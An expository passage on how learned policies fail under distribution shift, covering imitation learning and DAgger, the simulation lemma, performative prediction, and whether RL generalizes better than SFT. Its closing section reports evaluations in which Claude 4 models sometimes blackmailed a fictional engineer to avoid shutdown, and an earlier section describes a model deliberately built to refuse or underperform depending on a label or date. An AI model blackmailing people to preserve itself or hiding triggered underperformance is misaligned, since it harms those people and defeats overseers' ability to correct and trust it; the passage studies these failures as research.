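Imitation learning isolates the effect, since its training is ordinary supervised learning and only its use involves a sequence of actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that a policy picks a different action from the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. Over T steps,

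extra cost ≤ T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of later steps that an early error can spoil.

Say the delivery robot learns to copy a human operator and makes a wrong move on 1 percent of the steps along the operator's routes. Each delivery takes 100 steps. If a wrong move leaves the robot somewhere it has never seen, and it gets every later step wrong, its chance of still being on course after t steps is 0.99ᵗ. The expected number of steps lost is

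100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) = 100 − 62.8 = 37.2

If the robot corrects each error at once, it loses only 1 step on average. A test on held-out records of the operator gives an error rate of 1 percent whether or not the robot corrects its errors promptly. To measure the difference, testers have to let the policy act and compare its error rate in the situations it reaches with its error rate in those the operator reached.

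The limit T²ε is 100 in this example, which is uninformative because the task has only 100 steps. The quadratic growth is easier to see when errors are rarer. With one error in 10,000 steps and no recovery, the robot loses on average 0.5 steps in a task of 100 steps and 2 steps in a task of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the loss.

### How DAgger changes the data

More records of the expert may not help, because an expert who never goes off course never demonstrates how to get back. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which collects the missing data as follows:

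1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a policy on the records.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

Now let ε be the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε. If the robot loses at most 3 steps to each wrong move, a 1 percent error rate over 100 steps adds at most 3 steps in total. But even the expert can't recover from some errors, such as driving down the stairs. In that case u can be as large as T, and the limit is again quadratic in T.

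Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A policy trained only on a person's laps fell off as often with 20 laps of data as with fewer, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., a policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the data contained no example of Mario standing right next to an obstacle. DAgger's policies did reach those positions during training, and they learned to get free from the expert's advice there.

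In a third test the policy read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess at the previous letter as a clue to the next. Accuracy was 83.6 percent with ordinary training and 85.5 percent with DAgger. Ross and colleagues point out that the policy's past actions affect only a small part of its input, since its earlier guesses don't change the images of the letters. The size of the problem thus depends on how much the learner's actions affect its input.

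Language models make DAgger more practical, because a stronger model can serve as the expert and answer as many questions as the developers can afford. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to repair software, with a 30-billion-parameter model as the teacher. They randomly chose whether the student or the teacher acted on each turn, and increased the student's share during training. The teacher supplied its preferred action on every turn. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

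| Training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Imitating the teacher's own runs (SFT) | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

In on-policy distillation, the student always acts and the teacher grades each word. GRPO's poor result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because those runs used 293 training tasks while the others drew on 2,338. On the 466 test tasks, DAgger beat SFT by 4.4 points for the smaller student, which is less than two standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, but by 6.4 points for the larger student.

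Li and colleagues also measured the drift directly, as the average KL divergence between the smaller student and its teacher in situations the student had reached. With SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. The rise under SFT suggests that the student was still getting better at copying the teacher in the teacher's runs but getting worse at copying it in the student's own runs.

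Training only on situations the student reaches leaves a different gap, because a student that never gets close to a solution learns little about how to finish one. *CoRD* (2026) found that students starting on-policy distillation are 1.5 to 2.4 times further from the teacher in situations the teacher reaches than in their own, and that most of this difference remains after training.

### When the quadratic penalty is real

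The limit T²ε takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how many demonstrations a learner needs, and their answer is much more favourable to plain imitation. Their learner minimizes the log loss, the usual loss for language models. Suppose that the expert always responds to a situation in the same way and that the family of possible policies, Π, includes the expert's. With n demonstrations, the learner's return then falls short of the expert's by at most

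8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ, where R is the largest possible return and |Π| is the number of policies in the family. The number of steps doesn't appear. If the logarithm is 10 and n is 1,000, the learner loses at most 8 percent of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof counts episodes instead of steps. Until their first disagreement, the learner and the expert go through the same situations, so the chance of at least one disagreement in an episode is the same whichever of them is acting. The loss is at most this chance times R. More demonstrations reduce the chance. Longer ones don't raise it if the same network handles every step, because they also contain more labelled steps. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals the number of steps, and the loss grows linearly with episode length. In this setting, even a learner that can ask the expert questions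 can't do better in general. Foster and colleagues confirmed the prediction with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, where the loss as a share of the return did not grow with episode length. Their results for language generation were similar but less clear.

The quadratic penalty is real in at least two cases. In the first, the learner fits a separate policy for each step, so data from one step don't help with another. Hardly anyone builds systems this way, and DAgger helps if errors are recoverable. In the second, the expert acts partly at random in a task with rewards at every step. The number of demonstrations needed can then grow with the square of the task's length, even if the learner can question the expert, unless errors are recoverable.

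Errors also accumulate when no policy in the family can match the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measured the distance between whole sequences from the model and from the expert. Even if the best model in the family is within a squared distance of ε² from the expert, training on the log loss can return a model whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε² times the sequence length, up to a ceiling. They prove that any method that adds up a loss for each word has this problem, including methods that use DAgger-like losses. A different method could avoid the problem in principle, but they show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can come close to doing so for a simple class of models.

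This probably explains why the early DAgger experiments don't contradict Foster and colleagues. In the kart experiment, the policy was a linear function of a small image, so it couldn't reproduce everything a human driver does. In the Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state, which wasn't available to the learner. A small language model that imitates a much larger one is in a similar position.

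The problem can be even worse when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. A learner never matches the expert's angle exactly, so it disagrees at every step and counting disagreements is useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10 percent, an error of 1 millimetre becomes nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. Their theorem covers even systems in which disturbances die out without control, as long as the learner's policy is smooth and any randomness it adds does not depend on the situation. Two such systems can look the same in the available records, yet a policy that stabilizes one can destabilize the other.

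This is a worst case, and the walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments showed no such growth even though its actions were continuous. Some remedies also don't require an expert to be available throughout training. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two that robot engineers already use. In action chunking, the policy commits to several actions at a time without new observations in between, which gives it fewer chances to make a destabilizing correction. This works if the system settles down by itself. If it doesn't, engineers can add random noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the data include recoveries from small deviations. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, enough noise worked about as well as DAgger-like methods. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger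 sometimes did worse than noise, because its poor early policies led to situations that offered little to learn from.

### Small changes in the environment

A small change in the environment can also greatly affect a policy, though a change of the same size hardly affects a classifier. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the distribution of labelled pictures changes by a total variation distance of 1 percent, a classifier's accuracy can change by at most 1 percentage point.

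For a policy, suppose that the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) change by at most ε, measured in the same way, and that each reward lies between 0 and R. The simulation lemma says that the policy's expected return then changes by at most

γεR / (1 − γ)²

The return from any situation is at most R/(1 − γ). At each step, the change can move a share ε of the probability from the best situation to the worst, which lowers the return by up to εR/(1 − γ). Summing this reduction over all steps with discounting multiplies it by γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ). *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), which credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh, proves a version with twice the constant. That version uses the average change over the situations the policy visits instead of the largest change in any situation, and the average is often much smaller.

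Suppose the robot earns 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, so its return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The floor then becomes slippery, and each step brings a 1 percent chance that the robot falls and never gets up. The chance of still earning a reward after t steps is 0.99ᵗ, and discounting multiplies this by another 0.99ᵗ, so the return is

1 / (1 − 0.99²) = 50.3

A change of 1 percent per step has halved the robot's score. If the robot always gets up after losing one step, the same change lowers its score by only about 1 point out of 100.

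The lemma bounds the loss here at 99, about twice the actual loss. If the chance of a permanent fall is 2 percent, the return drops to 33.6, a loss of 66.4, but the bound rises to 198, more than the robot's full return of 100. Lobel (2024) points out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the usual bounds become meaningless for discount factors near 1, and derives a tight bound that grows more slowly than ε.

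The lemma has the same form as the limit for imitation, with 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps, in place of T. It also applies if the building hasn't changed but the robot's world model is wrong by ε. An error that is very low by supervised standards can therefore make a long plan worthless. To check for this, engineers can run the model forward for many steps from recorded starting points and compare the results with what happened, instead of testing single predictions.

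In a small grid world, one can estimate ε by counting transitions, but ε is useless when positions are exact. If a model predicts with certainty that the robot will stop at one point, and the robot always stops a millimetre away, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. The practical way to measure a change in the environment is therefore to run the same policy with and without the change and take the difference in return.

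### Data that change as the policy learns

As the robot learns to use the lift, it sees more lift doors and fewer stairwells. Wibowo and colleagues don't count this change as a shift, because the building is the same. Engineers can check that the building is the same by freezing the policy. If the mix of situations the robot encounters still changes from week to week, something outside the policy is changing.

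Engineers can calculate a similar check from old records. When they reweight whole paths, the ratio for each step is the product of two factors. One compares how likely the two policies were to choose the action, and the other compares how likely the environment was to respond as it did. If the engineers recorded the policies' action probabilities, they can divide out the first factor and use the second to detect a real change in the environment.

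These changes in the data can let the learner correct overestimates, which an offline learner can't do, but underestimates are harder to correct. Suppose the ramp succeeds 90 percent of the time and the lift 60 percent, and the robot tries each once, then always takes whichever has the better record. There is a 6 percent chance (0.1 × 0.6) that the ramp fails and the lift succeeds on these first tries. In that case, the ramp's record stays at zero and the lift's never falls that low, so the robot uses the worse route forever. Random exploration would eventually correct this. To measure how common the problem is, testers can force a trained agent to take the actions it avoids and compare the results with its estimates.

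A long series of changes in the data can also make a network learn new material more slowly than a freshly initialized one would, a decline called loss of plasticity. One likely cause is that some units get stuck at 0. Many networks consist of units that compute max(0, wx + b). Suppose a unit has w = 3, its inputs x lie between −1 and 1, and a period of unusual data pushes b down to −5. The unit then outputs 0 for every input. Small adjustments to w and b leave the output at 0, so the gradient is also 0, and further training on these inputs cannot make the unit active again. Another likely cause is that weights grow during training, so an update of a given size changes the network's behaviour less.

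Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill but can still learn a new one. Reinforcement learning makes loss of plasticity more likely because the situations the network trains on change with the policy, and the targets r + γQ(s′, a′) change with the network's own estimates. A classifier that trains on one task after another can lose plasticity in the same way, even without rewards.

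Researchers also measure loss of plasticity the same way in reinforcement learning and supervised learning. They save copies of the network during training, then train each copy and a new network on the same unfamiliar task for the same number of steps, such as predicting random numbers from a fixed set of inputs. If later copies end with larger errors than the new network, plasticity has declined. A return that stops rising is not enough evidence, since poor exploration can have the same effect. If plasticity has declined, engineers can reset part of the network or penalize large weights.

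Data also become outdated as the policy changes. An answer that a language model gave a thousand updates ago came from a different policy than the current one, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes such data as stale. Discarding them wastes the computation used to generate them, but reusing them means training on situations that the current model may no longer reach.

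### Two programs with the same weights

Even answers that a language model has just generated can come from a different policy than the one being trained. Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and calculate the updates with another, built for precision. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, explain that the two programs give the same answer different probabilities even with identical weights, because they differ in numerical precision and implementation. They say this training-inference mismatch is one of the main causes of unstable or collapsing training runs.

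The standard measure is an answer's probability in the training program divided by its probability in the generating program, which is 1 when the two agree perfectly. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its words or word pieces, so tiny differences can compound. If the ratio is 1.001 for every piece of a 5,000-piece answer, the ratio for the whole answer is about 148. If differences of that size are instead random and about equally often up and down, most of them cancel, and the ratio for the whole answer typically stays within about 7 percent of 1.

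The mismatch can distort training, for example by using up the change that clipping permits before the model has learned anything. This can happen when clipping applies to the ratio between the new training policy and the generating program. One remedy is to correct for the mismatch separately by weighting each answer by the ratio, up to a cap. Other remedies are to discard the answers with the most extreme ratios, lower the learning rate, or use number formats that bring the programs' results closer together.

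Liang and colleagues object that all these remedies improve the policy in the training program, while users get the one in the generating program. If both policies solve 60 percent of problems, an update could raise the training policy to 62 percent but lower the generating policy to 59 once the developers copy the new weights across. Their method estimates this gap after each update and restores the previous weights if it is too unfavourable. It had the best average performance on two models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They deliberately made the mismatch large by generating the answers with only 8 bits per number, so the benefit may be smaller under ordinary conditions.

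A supervised model can also lose accuracy when engineers compress it for use, but that happens once, after training. In reinforcement learning the mismatch affects every update, because the model learns from its own output.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A learner can also change the world outside its training loop. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback. In control feedback, a fixed policy reacts to its observations, as when a thermostat turns on the furnace because the room is cold. In behavioural feedback, the learner revises its policy based on the results it gets, as when a smart thermostat learns how early to start heating. In exogenous feedback, the wider setting changes in response to the policy. For example, if many homes get smart thermostats, people's idea of a comfortable temperature may change, and so may the demand on the power grid.

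Retrained supervised models can also show behavioural and exogenous feedback, and the study of such cases is called performative prediction. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that arises while model θ is in use. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that D doesn't depend on θ. If it does, each retraining produces

θₜ₊₁ = the model with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

and then changes the data again.

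Suppose an app forecasts that a motorway trip will take θ minutes. Some drivers avoid the motorway when the forecast is longer, so the trip takes 45 − 0.5θ minutes on average. If the first forecast is 40, the trip takes 25. Retrained on that result, the app forecasts 25, and the trip takes 32.5. The next forecasts are 32.5, 28.75 and 30.6, and they settle at 30, where the forecast is correct. If drivers react more strongly, so that the trip takes 66 − 1.2θ minutes, a forecast of 30 is still correct. But an app that starts at 31 then forecasts 28.8 and 31.4, and each retraining takes it further from 30.

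A model can also settle on a forecast that is correct only because the model acted on it. A video service that predicts little interest in a video will recommend it to few people, so the video will get few views, as predicted. A held-out test set doesn't reveal this, because the test data also come from D(θ).

A reinforcement learning agent rewarded for total watch time gains if its recommendations lead people to watch more later, so training encourages it to find such effects. A retrained predictor, by contrast, only minimizes its error, and its influence on viewers is a side effect. But neither method accounts for effects beyond its horizon. Gilbert and colleagues mention video creators who turn to outrage and conspiracy because a recommender favours attention-grabbing videos. Under Wibowo and colleagues' definition, this is a real shift in the environment, even though the policy caused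 it.

To measure the feedback, developers have to vary the predictions at random. The app's makers could add 4 minutes to the forecast on randomly chosen days. If the trip then takes 2 minutes less than on other days, each extra minute of forecast shortens the trip by half a minute, and the forecasts should settle as the model is retrained. Randomly varying the forecast between drivers on the same day would miss most of the effect, because both groups would share the same road.

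## Does reinforcement learning generalize better than supervised fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own behaviour, which can lead it astray but also gives it practice in the situations it will actually reach. Many researchers believe that this practice makes language models more robust, and they sum up the view by saying that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes. If they are right, reinforcement learning weakens some of the failures it shares with supervised learning. One part of their view is that a model trained with reinforcement learning copes better with changed tasks. The other part, which has held up better, is that the model keeps more of its old skills.

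### A card game and a walk through the city

The slogan comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which used two tasks whose rules could be changed. In GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and has to write a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, the model follows directions through real streets. It moves by compass direction in training and by turning left or right in the test. The prompt always states the current rule, so the model has all the information it needs.

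Chu and colleagues first gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model enough SFT to answer in the right format. They then continued training with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. They also tested changes in appearance, from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities. The table gives success rates under the changed conditions, in percent, except for new directions, where it gives the accuracy of single moves.

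| Task and change | Starting point | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as pictures, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Streets as text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Streets as pictures, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as pictures, new suit colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Streets as pictures, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

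Reinforcement learning did better than SFT in every row. When the rules changed, most of the gap came from SFT making the model worse. In the text card game, for example, SFT lowered the model's score by 8.1 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by only 3.5. When the appearance changed, most of the gap came from reinforcement learning's gains, and Chu and colleagues found that it also improved the model's recognition of the cards. The percentages for new cities are all multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests that the test had only 18 routes. If so, SFT lowered the score there by only one route.

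The reinforcement learning runs also let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. With one round of checking, training improved the score on the changed card game by only 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points for ten rounds, so some of the advantage depended on having several attempts. Reinforcement learning failed completely without the initial SFT, because the model's rambling answers couldn't be scored. It also couldn't fix a model that had already had too much SFT, because the model kept applying the training rule.

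### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares how much SFT and reinforcement learning make a model forget. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They ran each method with dozens of different settings, then compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills. Scores on tests of old skills barely changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but they fell as SFT improved it. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss of old skills.

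Their explanation is that a new task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model gives three correct answers to a question, A 30 percent of the time, B 9 percent and C 1 percent, and is wrong the other 60 percent. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in the same proportions, the model will give A 75 percent of the time, B 22.5 percent and C 2.5 percent. Its KL divergence from the starting model is log(1/0.4) = 0.92. If an SFT dataset contains only C, a model that learns it perfectly will also always be right, but it will have changed far more, with a divergence of log(1/0.01) = 4.6.

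Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the first solution has the lowest divergence of all solutions that are always right. They also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest such solution that the network can represent. In their language models, divergence on the new task explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. They averaged this divergence over the starting model's answers, while the theorem uses an average over the trained model's answers. In a small experiment with images, the two versions explained 96 and 93 percent of the variation, so the difference may not matter much.

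The image experiment also tested the effect of the training data separately from that of the algorithm. A small network that could recognize digits and clothing was trained to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. The task was simple enough that the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's existing answers. SFT on those labels made the network forget less about clothing than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a network trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning.

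Reinforcement learning, unlike SFT, can also penalize wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this matters with a method that trains only on the model's own correct answers, and it behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning. A method that used both good and bad answers from outside the model behaved like SFT. The advantage therefore comes from using the model's own answers, though the experiments don't explain why a large change on one task damages other skills.

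In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) measured how training changed a 32-billion-parameter model's probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word). On competition mathematics, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) left the probabilities nearly unchanged at more than 83 percent of token positions with one method and more than 98 percent with a more restrictive one. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions. Inserting a small share of the RLVR-trained model's tokens into the original model's answers recovered the gain in accuracy. A small share can still be many tokens, since 17 percent of a 5,000-token answer is 850.

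### Better data for supervised fine-tuning

If the source of the answers explains the difference, better data should make SFT generalize too. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For Sokoban, they trained models on a small grid with one box and moves called up, down, left and right. SFT models failed every time when the prompt renamed the moves, for example as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

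They then told a model to use numbers for its moves, without telling it that the game still accepted only the old words. It solved 93 percent of these puzzles, so it could still play but was ignoring the instruction. The instruction had been the same throughout training, so ignoring it had never hurt the model's performance. Lin and colleagues fixed this by giving the moves random names in each training example, much as moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels taught agents to look for it. They also tried adding written reasoning to the examples. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by Qwen2.5-7B.

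| Training | Original puzzle | Moves named by numbers | Moves named by random symbols | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| SFT, varied names | 91 | 89 | 84 | 53 | 33 | 9 |
| SFT, written reasoning | 100 | 80 | 22 | 53 | 57 | 28 |
| SFT, both | 100 | 98 | 100 | 74 | 58 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 55 | 34 | 36 | 10 |

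Training with varied names solved the renaming problem but didn't help with harder puzzles, for which the model needed examples of reasoning. SFT with both varied names and examples of reasoning scored higher than reinforcement learning on every Sokoban test. It also did better in most versions of the card game, though with five cards a Llama model scored 37 percent after reinforcement learning and 23 percent after SFT. The reinforcement learning baseline was not always strong, since the Llama model solved only 43 percent of the original Sokoban puzzles after that training. Lin and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which inflates the results for all the methods.

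Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that the usual comparison gives supervised fine-tuning (SFT) less data. Reinforcement learning may use eight answers per problem, while an SFT dataset often has one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve tasks from other fields. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem did worse. SFT came close when it used about 39,000 correct answers, the same number that reinforcement learning had generated. It matched reinforcement learning when they also added about 98,000 wrong answers to equal the total number generated, perhaps because wrong answers contain many correct steps. When 90 percent of the data came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10 percent from a larger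 model, SFT did better than reinforcement learning.

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to the range of solution methods it covers. They had a language model label the methods and found 138, many of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and the trained models then used these to solve problems in other fields.

Part of the measured transfer may simply come from the model learning to give answers that the scoring program could read. One of the twelve tests, MMLU-Pro, has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10 percent. The original model scored 9.2 percent and one trained by SFT on the larger model's answers scored 1.1, so the scoring program probably couldn't read many of their answers. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7 percent. Its gain on this test alone accounts for about 3 of the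 10 points that reinforcement learning added to the average.

Stopping training too early can also make SFT seem to generalize poorly. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions from a larger model. After one pass through the data, its scores in other fields had improved little or fallen. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 percent on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5 to 55.1 percent on programming. The quality of the solutions also mattered. Training on short human-written solutions to the same problems, some with missing steps, lowered the programming score to 20.4 percent. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse even when trained on the larger model's solutions.

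Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same starting model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to the choice of reward.

These results show that SFT can do more than memorize, but they don't make reinforcement learning redundant. Lin and colleagues' reasoning examples came from a model that had already learned the same puzzle by reinforcement learning, and so did most of Hou and colleagues' best dataset. For models that read images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the difference in generalization to data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples. Reinforcement learning automatically provides a large supply of varied answers close to the model's own, but developers can also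 obtain such answers in other ways.

### Agents in new environments

We can't judge from a card game how well the gains from reinforcement learning transfer to other tasks. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two language models as agents in one of five environments at a time, then tested each trained agent in all five. The agents shopped online (WebShop), answered questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafted items in a Minecraft-like game (TextCraft), did household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) or moved around a grid world (BabyAI). The table shows the change in score from the untrained model, in points.

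| Trained in | 3B model, same environment | 3B model, other four | 7B model, same environment | 7B model, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.56 | +6.29 | +57.91 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | +18.13 | +4.69 | +14.93 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | +59.38 | −0.66 | +47.25 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +78.62 | +4.91 | +65.44 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | +24.72 | +1.40 | +21.79 | −3.23 |

On average, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 51 points where it had trained and 3.3 points in unfamiliar environments. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 41 and 3.4 points, respectively. Of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments, 28 went up and 12 went down. Training therefore usually improved performance in unfamiliar environments, but by much less than where the model had trained.

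Training transferred better between similar environments. Training the larger model on SearchQA raised its WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07, apparently because it had learned to write better search queries. Transfer was much stronger within a single environment. Training the larger model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

The larger model's drop in performance after training in BabyAI comes almost entirely from WebShop, where its score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Its scores in the other three environments rose by an average of 1.8 points. Xi and colleagues attribute the WebShop drop to BabyAI's list of available actions, which appears at every step. They say the agent learned to rely on the list and struggled without it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model trained with the same list and its WebShop score rose by 13 points.

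Training in several environments worked better. An agent trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.50 in TextCraft, slightly higher than one trained only in TextCraft, while its WebShop score barely changed, from 86.50 to 86.32. Training in all five environments one after another gave about the same results as training in a mix of them. These results fit the claim that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. The study doesn't compare reinforcement learning with SFT, though, so it doesn't show which method would have transferred better.

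### A good method that disappears on harder problems

A model can learn a sound method for solving problems but abandon it when conditions change. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model the code of a function and one of its outputs, and asked for inputs that produce that output. Suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 143. The model can work backwards to find that the first digit must be 1 or 6, the second 4 or 9, and the third 3 or 8, which gives eight correct inputs. Or it can try whole three-digit strings until it finds some that work, though only those 8 of the 1,000 do.

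The model was trained with RLVR on 18 functions and tested on six others. On new problems of the usual size, it was right about 90 percent of the time and worked backwards in 85 percent of its answers. Its accuracy stayed above 80 percent when it was asked for more solutions. But when the functions also changed the length of the string, accuracy fell to 6 percent, and fewer than half the answers used the backward method. In most failures, the model kept guessing until it reached its length limit.

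The remedy was to devote half the training to functions with only one correct input per output. These problems are less like the hard test problems than the original training problems were, but working backwards is effective on them because each step has a definite answer. The new model was about as accurate as the old one on problems of the usual size, but on the harder problems it worked backwards almost twice as often and was much more accurate.

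The two models would have scored about the same on an ordinary held-out test. To detect the difference, Pang and Wang had another language model classify the models' reasoning. They counted an answer as guessing only if it consisted purely of guesses, which makes it less likely that a model started guessing because working backwards had already failed.

### What an artificial model can show

The weakness in Pang and Wang's model was unintended, but Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built one into a 1-billion-parameter model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They used SFT to teach the model to play two characters. Alice answers science questions correctly if the prompt has the label A and refuses if it has the label B. Bob does the opposite. After training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

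Suppose it answers as Alice with probability w, and either character is right with probability r when willing to answer. Its expected success is then

with label A: w r

with label B: (1 − w) r

Reinforcement learning on prompts labelled A should push w towards 1 and reduce success on prompts labelled B to zero. In the experiment, training on A raised accuracy from 40 to 63 percent with label A and lowered it from 40 percent to zero with label B, on the same questions. Training on B had the reverse effect. The pattern also appeared in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and when the researchers replaced the labels with two different sets of questions.

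This artificial construction proves that reward can rise in training while performance elsewhere collapses, even if the tasks are equally hard and the model could initially do both. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers planted the refusals and reinforcement learning only selected between two characters that already existed. It also doesn't count against reinforcement learning in particular. Only Alice gives correct answers to prompts labelled A, so SFT on those answers should also raise w.

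In another version of the experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues gave the tasks dates. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it kept underperforming on tasks from 2026 and 2027. A developer who kept retraining such a model on last year's tasks would see good results every time but deploy a model that performed badly on new ones. Models with a known fault like this are also useful for testing methods of finding faults.

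### From safe chat to safe action

Safety training also has to generalize, because developers can't train a model on every situation in which it might do harm. In tests of what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, a model works with tools in a fictional setting and can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 models sometimes did this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes the problem mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chat without tools, and good behaviour in chat had not reliably carried over to agent tasks.

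They suspect that the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, where an AI in a dramatic story often behaves badly. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave the AI another name. Adding tool descriptions to the chat training tasks substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the requests didn't need the tools.

The researchers then tried training on cases similar to the test. About 10,000 examples in which the assistant declined to misbehave lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples that also explained the assistant's ethical reasons lowered it to 3 percent, and nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1 percent. But separate automated audits found no corresponding improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such cases, had a blackmail rate near zero. In very different situations,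 however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

Training on chat data could improve a model's behaviour as an agent, depending on what the data taught. In one dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens (word pieces) of these chats improved the model's results on the agent test as much as training on 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test, and led to better results in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

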